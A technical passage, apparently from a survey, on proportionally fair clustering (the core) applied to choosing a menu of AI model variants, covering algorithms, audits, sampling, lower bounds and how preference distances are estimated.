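- the numbers oⱼ sum to at most k;
- for every candidate j, the candidates within γRⱼ of it have a combined openness of at least 1.

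The last constraint provides fairness. Rⱼ is the radius at which a ball around j first contains n/k users, and the developer sets γ. If the program opened only whole variants, every candidate j would have a chosen variant within γRⱼ. Any group that meets the quota has a member i at distance Rⱼ or more from j. By the triangle inequality, i would then be within d(i, j) + γRⱼ of a chosen variant, which is at most (1 + γ) · d(i, j). So j could not improve i's distance by more than a factor of 1 + γ, and the choice would be in the (1+γ)-core.

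The solution may open half of one candidate and half of another. Chen and colleagues turn it into k whole variants by adapting an existing rounding method for k-median, which weakens the guarantees on both total loss and fairness. If some choice in the ρ-core has total loss c, setting γ = 1 + ρ gives a choice with total loss at most 8c that is guaranteed only to be in the (27(1+ρ)+1)-core. They assume that users' positions are among the candidates. If there are no other candidates, the 27 falls to 13.

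These guarantees are weak. Even if an exact core choice exists, so that ρ = 1, the program's output is guaranteed only to be in the 55-core, or in the 27-core when the candidates are exactly the users' positions. The output may be much fairer, but the theorem alone gives little reason to trust it.

The methods mentioned earlier for optimising k-means under individual fairness are an alternative. When the candidates are exactly the users' positions, individual fairness with factor β means that every candidate j has a chosen variant within βRⱼ. Kellerhals and Peters prove that a set that satisfies this is in the (1+β)-core, or in the 2β-core if there are other candidates.

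When the candidate list is short, no approximation is necessary. There are 142,506 ways to choose 5 variants from 30, so a computer can test every set, discard those outside the core, and keep the one with the lowest total loss. If no set is in the core, it can choose among those with the smallest α. This seems the best method for a developer with a few dozen tested models. It becomes impractical for longer lists, since there are about 16 billion ways to choose 7 variants from 100.

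### Checking a menu

Developers who choose variants by k-means, product judgement or habit can check afterwards whether the result is fair. Chen and colleagues call this the audit problem, which is to find the smallest α for which a given choice X is in the α-core.

1. For a candidate y, divide each user's current loss by that user's distance from y. The ratio Dᵢ(X) / d(i, y) is the factor by which the user would gain from y.
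2. Sort the ratios from largest to smallest and take the one in position n/k, rounded up. This is the largest factor by which a full quota of users could all gain from y.
3. Do this for every candidate and take the largest result. If it is below 1, the answer is 1.

The table shows the audit of {0, 1} in the example with users at 10, 24, 36 and 40. Their current losses are 9, 23, 35 and 39. The other eight users have no loss, so their ratios can't raise the result. An infinite ratio means the candidate is at the user's position.

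| Candidate | Ratio for user at 10 | At 24 | At 36 | At 40 | Fourth largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ∞ | 1.64 | 1.35 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 24 | 0.64 | ∞ | 2.92 | 2.44 | 0.64 |
| 36 | 0.35 | 1.92 | ∞ | 9.75 | 0.35 |
| 40 | 0.30 | 1.44 | 8.75 | ∞ | 0.30 |

The chosen set is therefore in the 1.3-core, but not in the core for any smaller factor. The candidate at 36 would be almost ten times better for the user at 40, but this doesn't change the result because only three users would gain from it. The audit also identifies the missing variant and the users who want it, which is more useful to a developer than a score alone. The audit's running time is proportional to (k + m) · n.

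This simple procedure works because a user's gain from y does not depend on who else switches. If users also care who shares their cluster, the auditor can no longer compute each user's gain separately. Caragiannis and colleagues leave open whether any polynomial-time method can audit the core in that setting, even approximately.

Checking can also be hard for conditions that give larger groups several variants. He, Vollen and Elkind (2026) prove in *Check, Please* that verifying one such condition, mPJR, is coNP-complete. No polynomial-time test for it exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They define a related condition, mPJR+, that a developer can both achieve and check in polynomial time.

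### Working from a sample of users

A service with millions of users cannot ask all of them what they want. Chen and colleagues prove that a random sample is enough, and that the sample size needed does not depend on the number of users.

Given a factor α, a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, we draw a uniform random sample with on the order of (k³/ε²) · log(m/δ) users. With probability at least 1 − δ, simultaneously for every set X of k variants and every candidate y, the share of sampled users who would gain from y by more than a factor of α is within ε/k of the share in the whole population.

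The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. For one fixed pair of X and y, keeping the error to at most ε/k takes a sample of order k²/ε² times log(1/δ), where δ is the allowed failure probability. The guarantee has to hold for all pairs at once, and there are at most m^(k+1) of them. Dividing δ among them multiplies the sample size by roughly k · log m, which adds the third factor of k.

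If a choice is in the α-core for the sample, then with the same probability, no group of at least (1+ε)n/k users in the whole population can object by more than α. With k = 7 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee covers groups of at least 15.7% of users instead of 14.3%.

By Hoeffding's inequality, with 50 candidates, ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, a sample of about 8,000 users is enough for k = 3 and about 64,000 for k = 7. Auditing a menu that is already fixed takes fewer users, because only the 50 comparisons with that menu have to be accurate. For k = 7, about 19,000 users are enough, provided the developer did not use the same sample to choose the menu.

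Greedy Capture, Local Capture and the audit can all run on the sample. For a fixed k and ε, the running time of Greedy Capture and the audit is then nearly proportional to the number of candidates, regardless of the number of users. For model variants, sampling probably saves more on collecting preferences than on computation, since 64,000 surveys are expensive but feasible for a large service. However, the theorem holds only for a uniform sample. People who volunteer feedback may differ from those who don't, and collecting more answers from volunteers does not correct for that.

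### How the methods compare on data

Chen and colleagues used Local Capture as the fair heuristic in their 2019 experiments. Caragiannis and colleagues note that Greedy Capture was less fair than k-means++ on the iris and diabetes data, even though k-means++ has no fairness guarantee. On the network traffic data, Greedy Capture did about as well as Local Capture. Greedy Capture's guarantee limits how unfair its results can be in the worst case, but does not make it the fairest method on ordinary data.

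The KDD network-traffic data showed the largest gap between Local Capture and k-means++, but the comparison relied on sampling. The full data set has 18 million records in 23 classes, three of which account for 98.3% of the records. Chen and colleagues used 100,000 records and ran Local Capture with only 5,000 of them as users and 400 as candidates. They then measured the fairness of both methods against a fresh set of 400 candidates. The comparison is reasonable because both methods were tested against the same candidates, but using all 100,000 records as candidates could have revealed stronger objections to either result.

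Three extra centres were enough to reconcile the two aims on this data. That compares well with the worst case, in which a developer might need k extra centres to offer both the fair set and the k-means set.

Cookson and colleagues ran newer tests on the iris data, the diabetes data and a census data set with 48,842 people. Each person's loss was a weighted combination of the distance to the centre and the distance to the farthest other member of the cluster, and the tests used a range of weights. Exact audits are slow for such losses, so they drew samples of 100 points from the two larger data sets and repeated each test 40 times. k-means++ was notably unfair, especially with many clusters or when distance to the centre had most of the weight. But k-medoids, a standard method that approximately minimises total distance, came close to the exact core when distance to the centre had most of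 the weight.

The k-medoids result matters most for model variants, because users mainly care how well the variant itself suits them. It suggests that minimising total loss is often fair enough in practice, although it fails badly in the 12-user example. A developer whose candidate list is too long to search completely could start with k-medoids and audit the result. If the audit finds a serious objection, the developer could run Local Capture from that menu to try to remove the objection.

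## How close to exact fairness can any choice come?

Greedy Capture always finds a choice in the (1+√2)-core. No algorithm could always find one in the core itself, because for some populations the core is empty. Chen and colleagues show this with six users, six candidates and k = 3. The users and candidates form two identical areas extremely far apart. These are the distances in one area:

| User | Distance to x₁ | Distance to x₂ | Distance to x₃ |
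|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| a₂ | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| a₃ | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Two users make a quota. With three variants for two areas, one area gets at most one variant. If the area in the table gets only x₁, a₁ and a₂ can both halve their distances by switching to x₃, a₁ from 4 to 2 and a₂ from 2 to 1. If it gets only x₃, a₁ and a₃ can do the same by switching to x₂. If it gets only x₂, a₂ and a₃ can do the same by switching to x₁. The α-core is therefore empty for every α below 2.

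Voting theorists call this pattern a Condorcet cycle. In each area, two users out of three prefer x₃ to x₁, two prefer x₂ to x₃, and two prefer x₁ to x₂, so whichever of the three is chosen, a majority prefers another.

### Why the triangle inequality matters

If the distances in the table were 1, t and t² instead of 1, 2 and 4, the same pairs of users would object, and each user in those pairs would gain by a factor of t. If t could be arbitrarily large, no finite α could be guaranteed.

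The path from a₁ through x₂ and a₃ to x₁ has length 1 + t + 1, so by the triangle inequality the direct distance from a₁ to x₁, which is t², can be at most t + 2. That holds only when t is at most 2, so Chen and colleagues chose the most extreme numbers that this cycle allows.

A developer who uses raw dissatisfaction scores as distances has no such protection. On a scale from 1 to 100, t could be 10, which means that every choice would leave a quota of users who could all cut their scores to a tenth of what they were.

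Another way to weaken the core is to require larger groups instead of larger gains, and this works without the triangle inequality. *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) lists several such results. One guarantees a choice that no group at least 32 times the usual size can block, assuming only that an extra variant never makes a user worse off. Later work reduced the multiplier to 3.651, at least for users who approve or disapprove of each candidate. These guarantees are of little use for a short menu. With k = 7, no group can be 32 times the usual size, and a group needs more than 52% of users to be 3.651 times the usual size.

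When users only mark which variants they approve of, Becker and colleagues prove that the exact core is never empty and that a polynomial-time algorithm can find a choice in it. This doesn't conflict with the cyclic table, since a₁ cannot use approvals to express liking x₂ more than x₃ and x₃ more than x₁. Their model also assumes that users gain from every additional variant they approve of, whereas someone choosing from a menu of personas may need only one.

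### The best known factors

The table gives the best bounds known as of late 2026 for the case where the developer knows the distances. For any α below the lower bound in the middle column, some population has an empty α-core. The last column gives a factor α for which the α-core is never empty.

| Setting | Lower bound | Factor always achievable |
|---|---|---|
| Any distances, any candidate set | 2.1508 | 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414 |
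| Any distances, every user's position is a candidate | 2 | 2 |
| Straight-line distance, every point is a candidate | 2/√3 ≈ 1.155 | 2 |
| L₁ or L∞ distance, every point is a candidate | 1.4 | 2 |
| Distance along a tree, every node is a candidate | 1 | 1 |

All these figures hold for both the Hare and the Droop quota.

*Proportionally Fair Clustering Revisited* (Micha and Shah, 2020) gives the results for straight-line distance. Its lower bound uses two equilateral triangles with sides of length 1, far apart, with a user at each corner and k = 3. The users in one triangle must share a single variant. Wherever that variant is, its distances to the three corners add up to at least √3, so the two largest add up to at least 2/√3. The users at those two corners are 1 apart. If they propose the point that divides the line between them in proportion to their current distances, each user's distance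 shrinks by a factor of at least 2/√3.

The upper bound of 2 relies on a fact known to the Greek geometer Apollonius, that the points at least α times closer to y than to x fill a ball whose radius is α/(α²−1) times the distance D between x and y. Suppose Greedy Capture has finished and some quota of users could each gain by more than a factor of α by switching to y. Let i be the first of these users that a growing ball reached, and let x be the variant at that ball's centre.

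1. The whole group fits inside the Apollonius ball. The centre of that ball is itself a candidate, so Greedy Capture would have opened it if x had not reached i first. So i is within D · α/(α²−1) of x.
2. User i is more than α times closer to y than to x, so D is less than i's distance to x multiplied by 1 + 1/α.
3. Together these give D < D/(α−1), which is possible only if α is below 2.

Micha and Shah suspect that 2/√3 is the best approximation factor that can always be achieved for straight-line distance. If so, choices could come much closer to exact fairness than any current algorithm guarantees.

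L₁ distance adds up the differences on all traits, and L∞ distance takes only the largest difference. The earlier bound on a user's regret used L∞ distance between reward weights. Micha and Shah show that Greedy Capture can do as badly as 1 + √2 under either distance. The better bound of 2 in the table follows from the August 2026 theorem explained below, which covers every case where users' positions are candidates.

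### When exact fairness is possible

A tree is a network with exactly one route between any two nodes, such as a classification of styles that branches from general to specific. If every user is located at a node and every node is a candidate variant, there is always a choice in the core. Micha and Shah's algorithm picks any node as the root and works upwards from the farthest nodes. Whenever a node and the remaining branches below it contain a quota of users, the algorithm selects the variant at that node and removes that part of the tree.

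The opened nodes cut the tree into pieces, each with fewer than a quota of users, because otherwise the algorithm would have opened its top node. A user who is closer to some node y than to every variant has a path to y that avoids all the variants. So all the users who prefer y are in the same piece as y, and there are too few of them to object.

Exact fairness is possible on a line, the simplest kind of tree. If users differ only in how long they want answers to be, and the developer can produce any length, then placing a variant at every (n/k)-th user in order of preferred length is exactly fair. Few real populations are probably this simple, but the example suggests that exact fairness becomes harder to achieve when people differ in several ways at once.

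A particular population can have a core choice even if its setting doesn't guarantee one. Micha and Shah prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, even for points in a plane with a finite candidate list. Their proof encodes a logic puzzle in chains of users where each user's nearest neighbour is the next one along. With a quota of two, at least one user in each neighbouring pair must get a variant. The developer has only enough variants for every second user, so the two possible patterns in each chain represent true and false.

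### Raising the lower bound to 2.1508

For seven years after Chen and colleagues' paper, nobody narrowed the gap between 2 and 1 + √2 for general distances. In June 2026, Cookson and colleagues raised the lower bound to 2.1508 by computer search. They made the search manageable by first proving that the Hare and Droop quotas have the same best possible factor.

One direction follows because any group that meets the Hare quota also meets the Droop quota. For the other direction, take a population of n users whose α-Droop core is empty for some k, and let s be the smallest number of users that meets the Droop quota.

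1. Make s copies of the population, extremely far apart, and allow n variants in total. There are now s · n users, so the Hare quota is s.
2. If every copy got at least k + 1 variants, there would be at least s(k + 1) of them, which is more than n. So some copy gets at most k.
3. In that copy, at least s users can all gain by more than a factor of α from the same candidate. They now meet the Hare quota, so the α-core is empty too.

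The six-user example has this form. One area alone has three users, and its α-Droop core is empty for k = 1 and every α below 2. Since s = 2, the construction makes two copies of this area and allows three variants.

This equivalence holds for the worst case over all populations and all k. For a particular menu, the Droop quota can still be harder to satisfy.

Because of the equivalence, Cookson and colleagues needed to search only for populations with k = 1 under the Droop quota, where an objection needs a strict majority. They draw an arrow from candidate x to candidate y if a majority would each gain by more than a factor of α from switching. A candidate with no outgoing arrow is in the α-Droop core. If every candidate has an outgoing arrow, following the arrows eventually leads back to an earlier candidate, forming a cycle. The problem is then to find the largest α for which the triangle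 inequality allows such a cycle.

The cycles also give a short proof that 1 + √2 is always achievable for k = 1. Suppose the arrows go from c₀ to c₁ to c₂, and so on around the cycle. Any two majorities share at least one user, so let iₜ be a user in both the majority that moves to cₜ and the majority that moves on to cₜ₊₁. Let rₜ be the distance from iₜ to cₜ.

1. User iₜ₊₁ gains by more than a factor of α in moving from cₜ to cₜ₊₁, so α · rₜ₊₁ is less than this user's distance to cₜ.
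2. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most rₜ₊₁ + d(iₜ, cₜ₊₁) + rₜ. The middle term is less than rₜ/α, because iₜ gains from the same move.
3. Rearranging gives rₜ₊₁ < rₜ · (α+1)/(α(α−1)).

After a full trip around the cycle, the distance must return to its starting value. It would have shrunk if the multiplier (α+1)/(α(α−1)) were 1 or less, so the multiplier must be above 1, which is true only when α is below 1 + √2.

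To find large values of α below that limit, Cookson and colleagues prove that it is enough to examine m candidates in a single cycle and at most m user positions, each with some share of the population. They then use a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The whole-number variables record which users belong to which majority, and the others give the population shares and distances. By running the program with different values of α, they find the exact limit for each small number of candidates:

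| Number of candidates | Best factor always achievable (k = 1, Droop quota) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.0775 |
| 6 | 2.1019 |

These four values also have proofs that do not rely on the program's output. The values apply directly when a developer must pick one shared policy from a handful of tested models. With five models, for example, there is always one that no majority could all improve on by more than a factor of 2.0775.

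The program became too slow beyond six candidates. Cookson and colleagues therefore worked out by hand which users should belong to which majority, and used an ordinary linear program only to find the distances. Their best pattern has 37 candidates and 37 user positions, and it gives a lower bound of 2.1508. Another pattern might give a higher bound, so the limit for general distances could still be anywhere from 2.1508 to 1 + √2 (about 2.4142).

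### The same problem in spatial voting

Research on elections had arrived at nearly the same bounds independently. In spatial voting games, voters and proposals are points, and voters prefer proposals closer to them. Aronov, de Berg and colleagues (2020), in *On beta-Plurality Points in Spatial Voting Games*, study proposals that no rival beats by a wide margin. A proposal p is a β-plurality point if, for every rival q, at least half of the voters v satisfy

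β · d(v, p) ≤ d(v, q).

With β = 1, this means no majority strictly prefers any rival to p. A smaller β favors p by shrinking its distance from every voter.

Kellerhals and Peters noticed that this is the α-Droop core for k = 1, with α = 1/β. If p fails the condition for some q, then p is more than 1/β times as far away as q for more than half of the voters. This is an objection under the Droop quota, and the argument also works in reverse.

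Filtser and Filtser (2020), in *Plurality in Spatial Voting Games with constant β*, prove that a β-plurality point always exists for β = √2 − 1, which corresponds to α = 1 + √2. They also give an example where no β above 1/2 is possible, with three voters equally spaced around a circle of length 1 and distances measured along the circle. If the proposal p is at distance z ≤ 1/6 from the nearest voter, the other two are at distances 1/3 − z and 1/3 + z from p. Those two voters are 1/3 apart on the arc that doesn't contain p, so a rival on that arc can be at distance (1/3 − z)/2 from the first and (1/3 + z)/2 from the second. Wherever p is, some rival is therefore exactly half as far as p from two of the three voters.

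In their June paper, Cookson and colleagues adapt the circle to the case where the candidates are the users' positions. They put 30% of users at each of the three points and spread the other 10% evenly around the circle, so every point on it has a candidate nearby. Any two of the large groups still form a majority. As the spacing between the spread-out users shrinks, the factor approaches 2, and copying the population gives the same bound for the Hare quota. Chen and colleagues had reached only 1.5 in this setting. Cookson and colleagues note that a 2024 bachelor's thesis by Phuoc Lucky Trinh had already reached 2 with a more complicated example.

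For straight-line distance, more is known about choosing one variant than about choosing several. According to Kellerhals and Peters, earlier work showed that the best possible factor for one variant is exactly 2/√3 in a plane, and that about 1.8 is enough in any number of dimensions. They could not extend those methods to larger k because the methods construct only one point.

### Why a factor of 2 is enough when users' positions are candidates

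In August 2026, Cookson and colleagues proved that the 2-Droop core is never empty when every user's position is a candidate. The chosen variants can all be at users' positions, and the guarantee holds against every other candidate, even if there are infinitely many. The theorem shows that a 1/2-plurality point always exists in spatial voting, where any point in the space can usually be a proposal.

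The proof first allows the developer to choose fractions of variants. A fractional choice spreads a total mass of 1 over the candidates, with a mass of 1/k standing for one whole variant. A group with a share w of the users can propose any fractional choice with a total mass of at most w.

Let δ be the smallest share above 1/(k+1) that a group of users can have. User i's radius Rᵢ is the shortest distance within which i finds a mass of at least δ. The user's loss is now this radius instead of the distance to the nearest variant.

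The next step uses a 1967 theorem by the economist Herbert Scarf about games in which groups can act on their own but members cannot pay one another. Scarf proved that such a game has a non-empty core if it is "balanced", which here means that proposals from overlapping groups can be averaged into one that is feasible for everybody together.

For example, take three users with equal shares and k = 1, so that δ = 2/3. Suppose each of the three possible pairs has a proposal with a mass of 2/3, all of it near both members. Adding half of each proposal gives a total mass of 3 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 1, which equals the three users' combined share. Each user belongs to two of the pairs, so each still has a mass of 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3 nearby. The same calculation works for any collection of weighted groups in which the weights of each user's groups add up to 1. It would fail with whole variants,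 because half a variant can't be chosen.

By Scarf's theorem, there is a fractional choice for which no group is large enough to claim a proposal that gives every member a smaller radius. The proof converts this fractional choice into whole variants as follows.

1. Draw a ball around each user i with radius Rᵢ, and go through the users from the smallest radius to the largest.
2. Open a variant at a user's position if the user's ball doesn't overlap the ball of any user already chosen.

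Each chosen user's ball has mass at least δ. Since these balls are disjoint and the total mass is 1, there are at most 1/δ of them, which is fewer than k + 1. So the procedure opens at most k variants.

If it passes over user i, then i's ball shares some candidate c with the ball of a chosen user j, and Rⱼ is at most Rᵢ. The triangle inequality gives

d(i, j) ≤ d(i, c) + d(c, j) ≤ Rᵢ + Rⱼ ≤ 2Rᵢ.

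Every user i therefore has a variant within distance 2Rᵢ. If a group with more than 1/(k+1) of the users could all more than halve their distance by switching to some candidate y, each member i would be less than Rᵢ away from y. The group could then put a mass of δ on y and give every member a smaller radius, which Scarf's theorem rules out.

The circle with three users illustrates the proof. One suitable fractional choice puts a mass of 1/3 halfway between each pair of neighbours. Each user then has a mass of 2/3 within a distance of 1/6, so every radius is 1/6. The three balls touch at the halfway points, so the procedure opens a variant at only one user. The other two users are at distance 1/3 from it, twice their radius. Both could halve their distance by switching to the point between them, so the factor of 2 cannot be improved here.

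The proof requires users' positions to be candidates because the procedure opens variants at those positions. With an arbitrary candidate list, the procedure could instead open a candidate inside each chosen ball. That candidate might be another Rⱼ from the ball's center, so the bound would become 3Rᵢ and the factor 3, which is worse than Greedy Capture's guarantee.

Cookson and colleagues report that ChatGPT-5.6 Sol generated the proofs of the theorem and all its supporting lemmas. The model failed when they first asked for the full result, even after many rounds. They then asked about the β-plurality problem, and it produced a simple proof for k = 1 that rounds the solution of a linear program. When they gave it that proof and suggested a similar strategy for general k, it produced the argument from Scarf's theorem. They say they verified the proof and rewrote it heavily for clarity, keeping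 the core arguments. The proof is short enough to check line by line, so its origin is no particular reason to doubt it.

### Finding a choice with a factor of 2

The August theorem does not come with a fast algorithm. Turning the right fractional choice into whole variants is easy, but finding that fractional choice may be hard. The proof gets it from Scarf's theorem, and Cookson and colleagues point out that finding the outcome Scarf's theorem promises is, in general, PPAD-complete. Like finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, this problem always has a solution, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one. The fractional choices in this proof are a special case, and whether they are easier to find is an open question.

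Testing every set is impractical with thousands of user positions to choose from, and Local Capture is not guaranteed to find a set with α = 2.

Greedy Capture is fast on a finite list, so a developer could run it on the users' positions alone. Its usual factor of 1 + √2 then applies to objections in favour of other users' positions. Micha and Shah prove that the factor at most doubles when users can propose any point in the space. If a group wants some point y, let j be the member closest to y. By the triangle inequality, every other member is at most twice as far from j as from y, so proposing j's position instead loses at most a factor of 2. This gives a factor of about 4.83, well above the 2 that the August theorem shows to be possible.

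Micha and Shah show that, with straight-line distance, a polynomial-time method can guarantee any factor above 2, although running Greedy Capture over all points in the space is NP-hard when the number of dimensions is large.

### A fixed list of trained models

The August theorem applies to a developer choosing from a fixed list of trained models only if the list contains a perfect match for every user. For a fixed list, the best general guarantee is still 1 + √2, and the 37-candidate example shows that no general guarantee can be as low as 2.

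The difference between 2 and 2.414 is probably not a good reason to train more models. Both figures are worst cases, and a developer with a few dozen models can compute the best factor for its own users by testing every set. It matters more that, when users' positions are candidates, the guarantee covers objections in favour of any variant in the preference space, including ones that nobody has trained.

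Adding a model matched to a real user can also improve the factor. In the cyclic table, suppose the distance between two users is the shortest route through a candidate, which makes any two users 3 apart. If the developer trains a model for a₁ and offers only that one in the area, a₂ and a₃ each have a loss of 3. Their best joint alternative is x₁, which is 2 from a₂ and 1 from a₃, so switching would reduce a₂'s loss by a factor of only 1.5. With the original three models, the best possible factor was 2.

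The theorem requires every user's position to be a candidate, and developers may have good reasons not to allow that. Some users may want a model that would fail a safety test, and others may have given too few labels for the developer to train a model that matches them. If the developer excludes those positions, the factor of 2 is no longer guaranteed, and the developer should audit the resulting menu.

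## What does distance in a preference space measure?

The guarantees so far assume that the distances between users and variants are known. In practice a developer has to estimate them, usually from comparisons in which a person saw two responses and picked one. A developer can turn these choices into positions in several ways, and a distance of 0.3 can mean different things under different methods.

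### Three ways to place users

When positions are weights on a fixed list of reward functions, as in the work of Kim, Moondra and colleagues, they are easy to interpret because each axis has a name, such as helpfulness or conciseness. But somebody has to supply the weights, and they can't represent a preference for something that none of the reward functions measures.

Factorised rewards avoid the fixed list. The reward that user u gets from response y to prompt x is

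r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y),

where φ(x, y) is a list of features of the response and w_u is the user's list of weights on those features. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, learn the features and the weights together from many users' comparisons. Both assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of picking y₁ over y₂ is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the reward of y₁ minus the reward of y₂. Once the features are fixed, a new user only has to answer enough questions to pin down a short list of weights. Shenfeld and colleagues need 10 to 20, and they pick each question to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible.

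The data must record which answers came from the same person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that anonymous comparisons do not reveal even the average reward across types of user. In one of its examples, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. A standard training method then favours medium summaries, which have the lowest average reward.

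The third approach places users by what they write, using an embedding model that turns each text into a list of numbers. Ordinary embeddings put texts close together when they share a topic and wording, even if their authors disagree. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) correct this by training on synthetic triplets. Each triplet has an opinion, a version with the same stance in different words, and a version with nearly the same words and the opposite stance. The training rewards the model for putting the opinion closer to the version that shares its stance than to the version that shares its wording. A developer could use such a model to compare a user's description of the assistant they want with descriptions of several personas.

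### How well do the positions predict choices?

A position in a preference space is useful only if it predicts choices that the developer did not use to estimate it. For factorised rewards, the evidence from real users that it does so is weak.

Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% accuracy for new users on PRISM, a data set of ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries, compared with 61.0% for one shared reward model. These figures are unreliable. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that the released code formatted preferred responses as plain text and rejected ones as bracketed lists, so a model could tell them apart without learning anything about preferences. After the correction, accuracy in their runs fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. They add that the bug affected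 the published results, citing private correspondence with Bose and colleagues.

Eldagla and colleagues then split each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part. The shared part predicted choices better than the pretrained model did, on both PRISM and a second data set called Community Alignment. The personal part didn't reliably improve predictions on either, and removing it changed accuracy on Community Alignment by less than 0.1 percentage points. Scarce data doesn't obviously explain this result on Community Alignment, since the median user had 225 comparisons and even users with at least 250 showed no gain. The method can find strong differences. After the researchers planted two opposing tastes in the PRISM data, its accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. Real differences may be weaker than the planted ones, or the features may not capture them.

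A test with live conversations gave a similar result. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later and had them talk to four models without knowing which was which. People preferred a model with a learned embedding for each user to a generic model, but the personalised model was only marginally better than one trained on everyone's pooled preferences. Some participants' tastes may have changed in those two years, which would make personalisation look less useful than it was at first.

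Shenfeld and colleagues report more positive results. With fewer than ten answers per user, their method beat a single shared reward by 10–15% on AUC-ROC, a standard measure of how well a model separates preferred from rejected responses. However, most of their labels came from language models simulating users, and Kirk and colleagues found that simulated users predict individual judgements much worse than people's own earlier judgements do. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested 28 volunteers, who preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's default 67% of the time. The researchers did not check whether another volunteer's weights would have worked just as well.

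Text embeddings do somewhat better, although on a different task. Blair and colleagues tried to predict which of two statements a person would rate higher, across 11 data sets from online deliberations and surveys. Their best untuned model was right 65.2% of the time, and general tuning raised this to 68.6%. On triplets built so that wording and stance conflict, tuning raised accuracy from 48.3% to 80.0%. Another method kept the original embedding and used votes on the same topic to learn which of its directions matter. It reached 77.6% on the ordinary data. General tuning lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 65.9% on the one data set about chatbot personalisation, which is the closest to choosing variants.

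Large general-purpose models have not solved the problem either. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, scored no higher than 76% in any domain.

Errors of this size can make a set of variants appear to violate the core when it doesn't. Suppose no user prefers candidate y to their best chosen variant, but the developer gets this comparison wrong for 22% of users. With k = 7, the Hare quota is about 14%, so these users would look like a blocking coalition. Errors are probably more common when the two variants suit a user almost equally well, so many of the false objections would be about small gains.

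In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) note that PRISM users average only 5.7 conversations, too few to justify assigning a user a single exact position. They represent each user by a probability distribution over positions, which is narrower when the evidence is more consistent. A developer could draw many sets of positions from these distributions and audit the menu against each set. An objection that appears in nearly every draw deserves more weight than one that appears in only a few.

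Eldagla and colleagues use a simple check that can be run before any clustering. They predict each user's held-out choices twice, once with that user's own reward and once with another user's, chosen at random. The user's own reward was 40 percentage points more accurate for synthetic users with planted tastes, but the difference was about zero on PRISM and Community Alignment. A clustering algorithm will return k variants in either case, but when the difference is about zero, the groups are probably noise, and a single variant would serve people about as well.

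### Do the data determine the distances?

With factorised rewards, which users are closest to each other may not be fixed. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that one can multiply every user's weights by an invertible matrix and undo the change in the features without changing any predicted reward.

Suppose Ana's weights are (1, 1), Ben's are (2, 1) and Cleo's are (1, 3). Ana is at distance 1 from Ben and 2 from Cleo. If we divide the first feature by 10 and multiply everyone's first weight by 10, all predictions stay the same, but Ana is now at distance 10 from Ben and still 2 from Cleo. Bose and colleagues require each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, which limits such changes but does not always rule them out.

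The remedy is to compute distance from the model's predictions. For instance, a developer can take a fixed set of response pairs, list the reward gap that the model predicts for each user on each pair, and use the straight-line distance between two users' lists. Rescaling the features does not change these gaps.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who chooses consistently gets larger weights than someone with the same taste who answers carelessly, and straight-line distance counts this as a difference in taste. The angle between their lists of weights seems the better default for choosing variants, because it doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights, and multiplying a reward function by a positive number does not change which response is best.

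Factorised rewards also imply that a user who likes warmth always wants more of it, whereas a user with an ideal point can find a response too warm. Blair and colleagues compared the two assumptions on the same embeddings. Scoring statements by distance from the user's position did about as well as multiplying two vectors on ordinary data (77.6% against 77.9%) and clearly better on the triplets with conflicting wording (81.1% against 73.3%). This is decent evidence that distance is a good way to model opinions. Shenfeld and colleagues found the reverse when they tested PAL, an ideal-point method, but they built their synthetic users from simple likes and dislikes, such as "verbose" or "concise", which favours a model in which more is always better.

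### Which measures are metrics?

Greedy Capture's guarantee needs the triangle inequality. Straight-line (Euclidean) distance satisfies it, and so does the angle between two vectors. Two common alternatives do not:

- **Squared distance.** For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the two short steps have squared length 1 each, but going directly from 0 to 2 gives 4.
- **One minus cosine.** For vectors pointing at 0°, 60° and 120°, each step of 60° counts as 0.5, but the full 120° counts as 1.5.

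For vectors of length 1, one minus cosine is half the squared straight-line distance, so both fail to be metrics for the same reason. Work on preference spaces often uses these measures. Blair and colleagues take a user's utility to be minus the squared distance, and Lee and colleagues use a squared distance to compare their distributions. Taking the square root gives a metric in both cases. Kraiczy and colleagues give users and responses vectors of length 1 and let reward be the cosine of the angle between them. A developer can then use the angle itself as the distance, since a smaller angle always means a higher reward.

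Squaring every distance, or rescaling distances in any other way that preserves their order, leaves the exact core unchanged because the core depends only on which of two variants is closer to each user. Greedy Capture also returns the same set, provided it breaks ties the same way, because its balls reach the users in the same order.

Squaring the distances squares the factor α, because a group that could cut its distances to a third could cut its squared distances to a ninth. Greedy Capture's factor of 1 + √2 therefore becomes (1 + √2)², or about 5.83, for squared distance and for one minus cosine.

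A developer can also report a lower α without serving anyone better. The square root of a metric is always another metric, so a menu that is in the 4-core under the original distances is in the 2-core under their square roots. So a claim about α needs some reason to think that twice the distance is twice as bad. Blair and colleagues mainly test whether the order of distances matches each person's ranking, and they say they have not established whether absolute distances are calibrated. Their results are therefore more relevant to the exact core than to any particular α.

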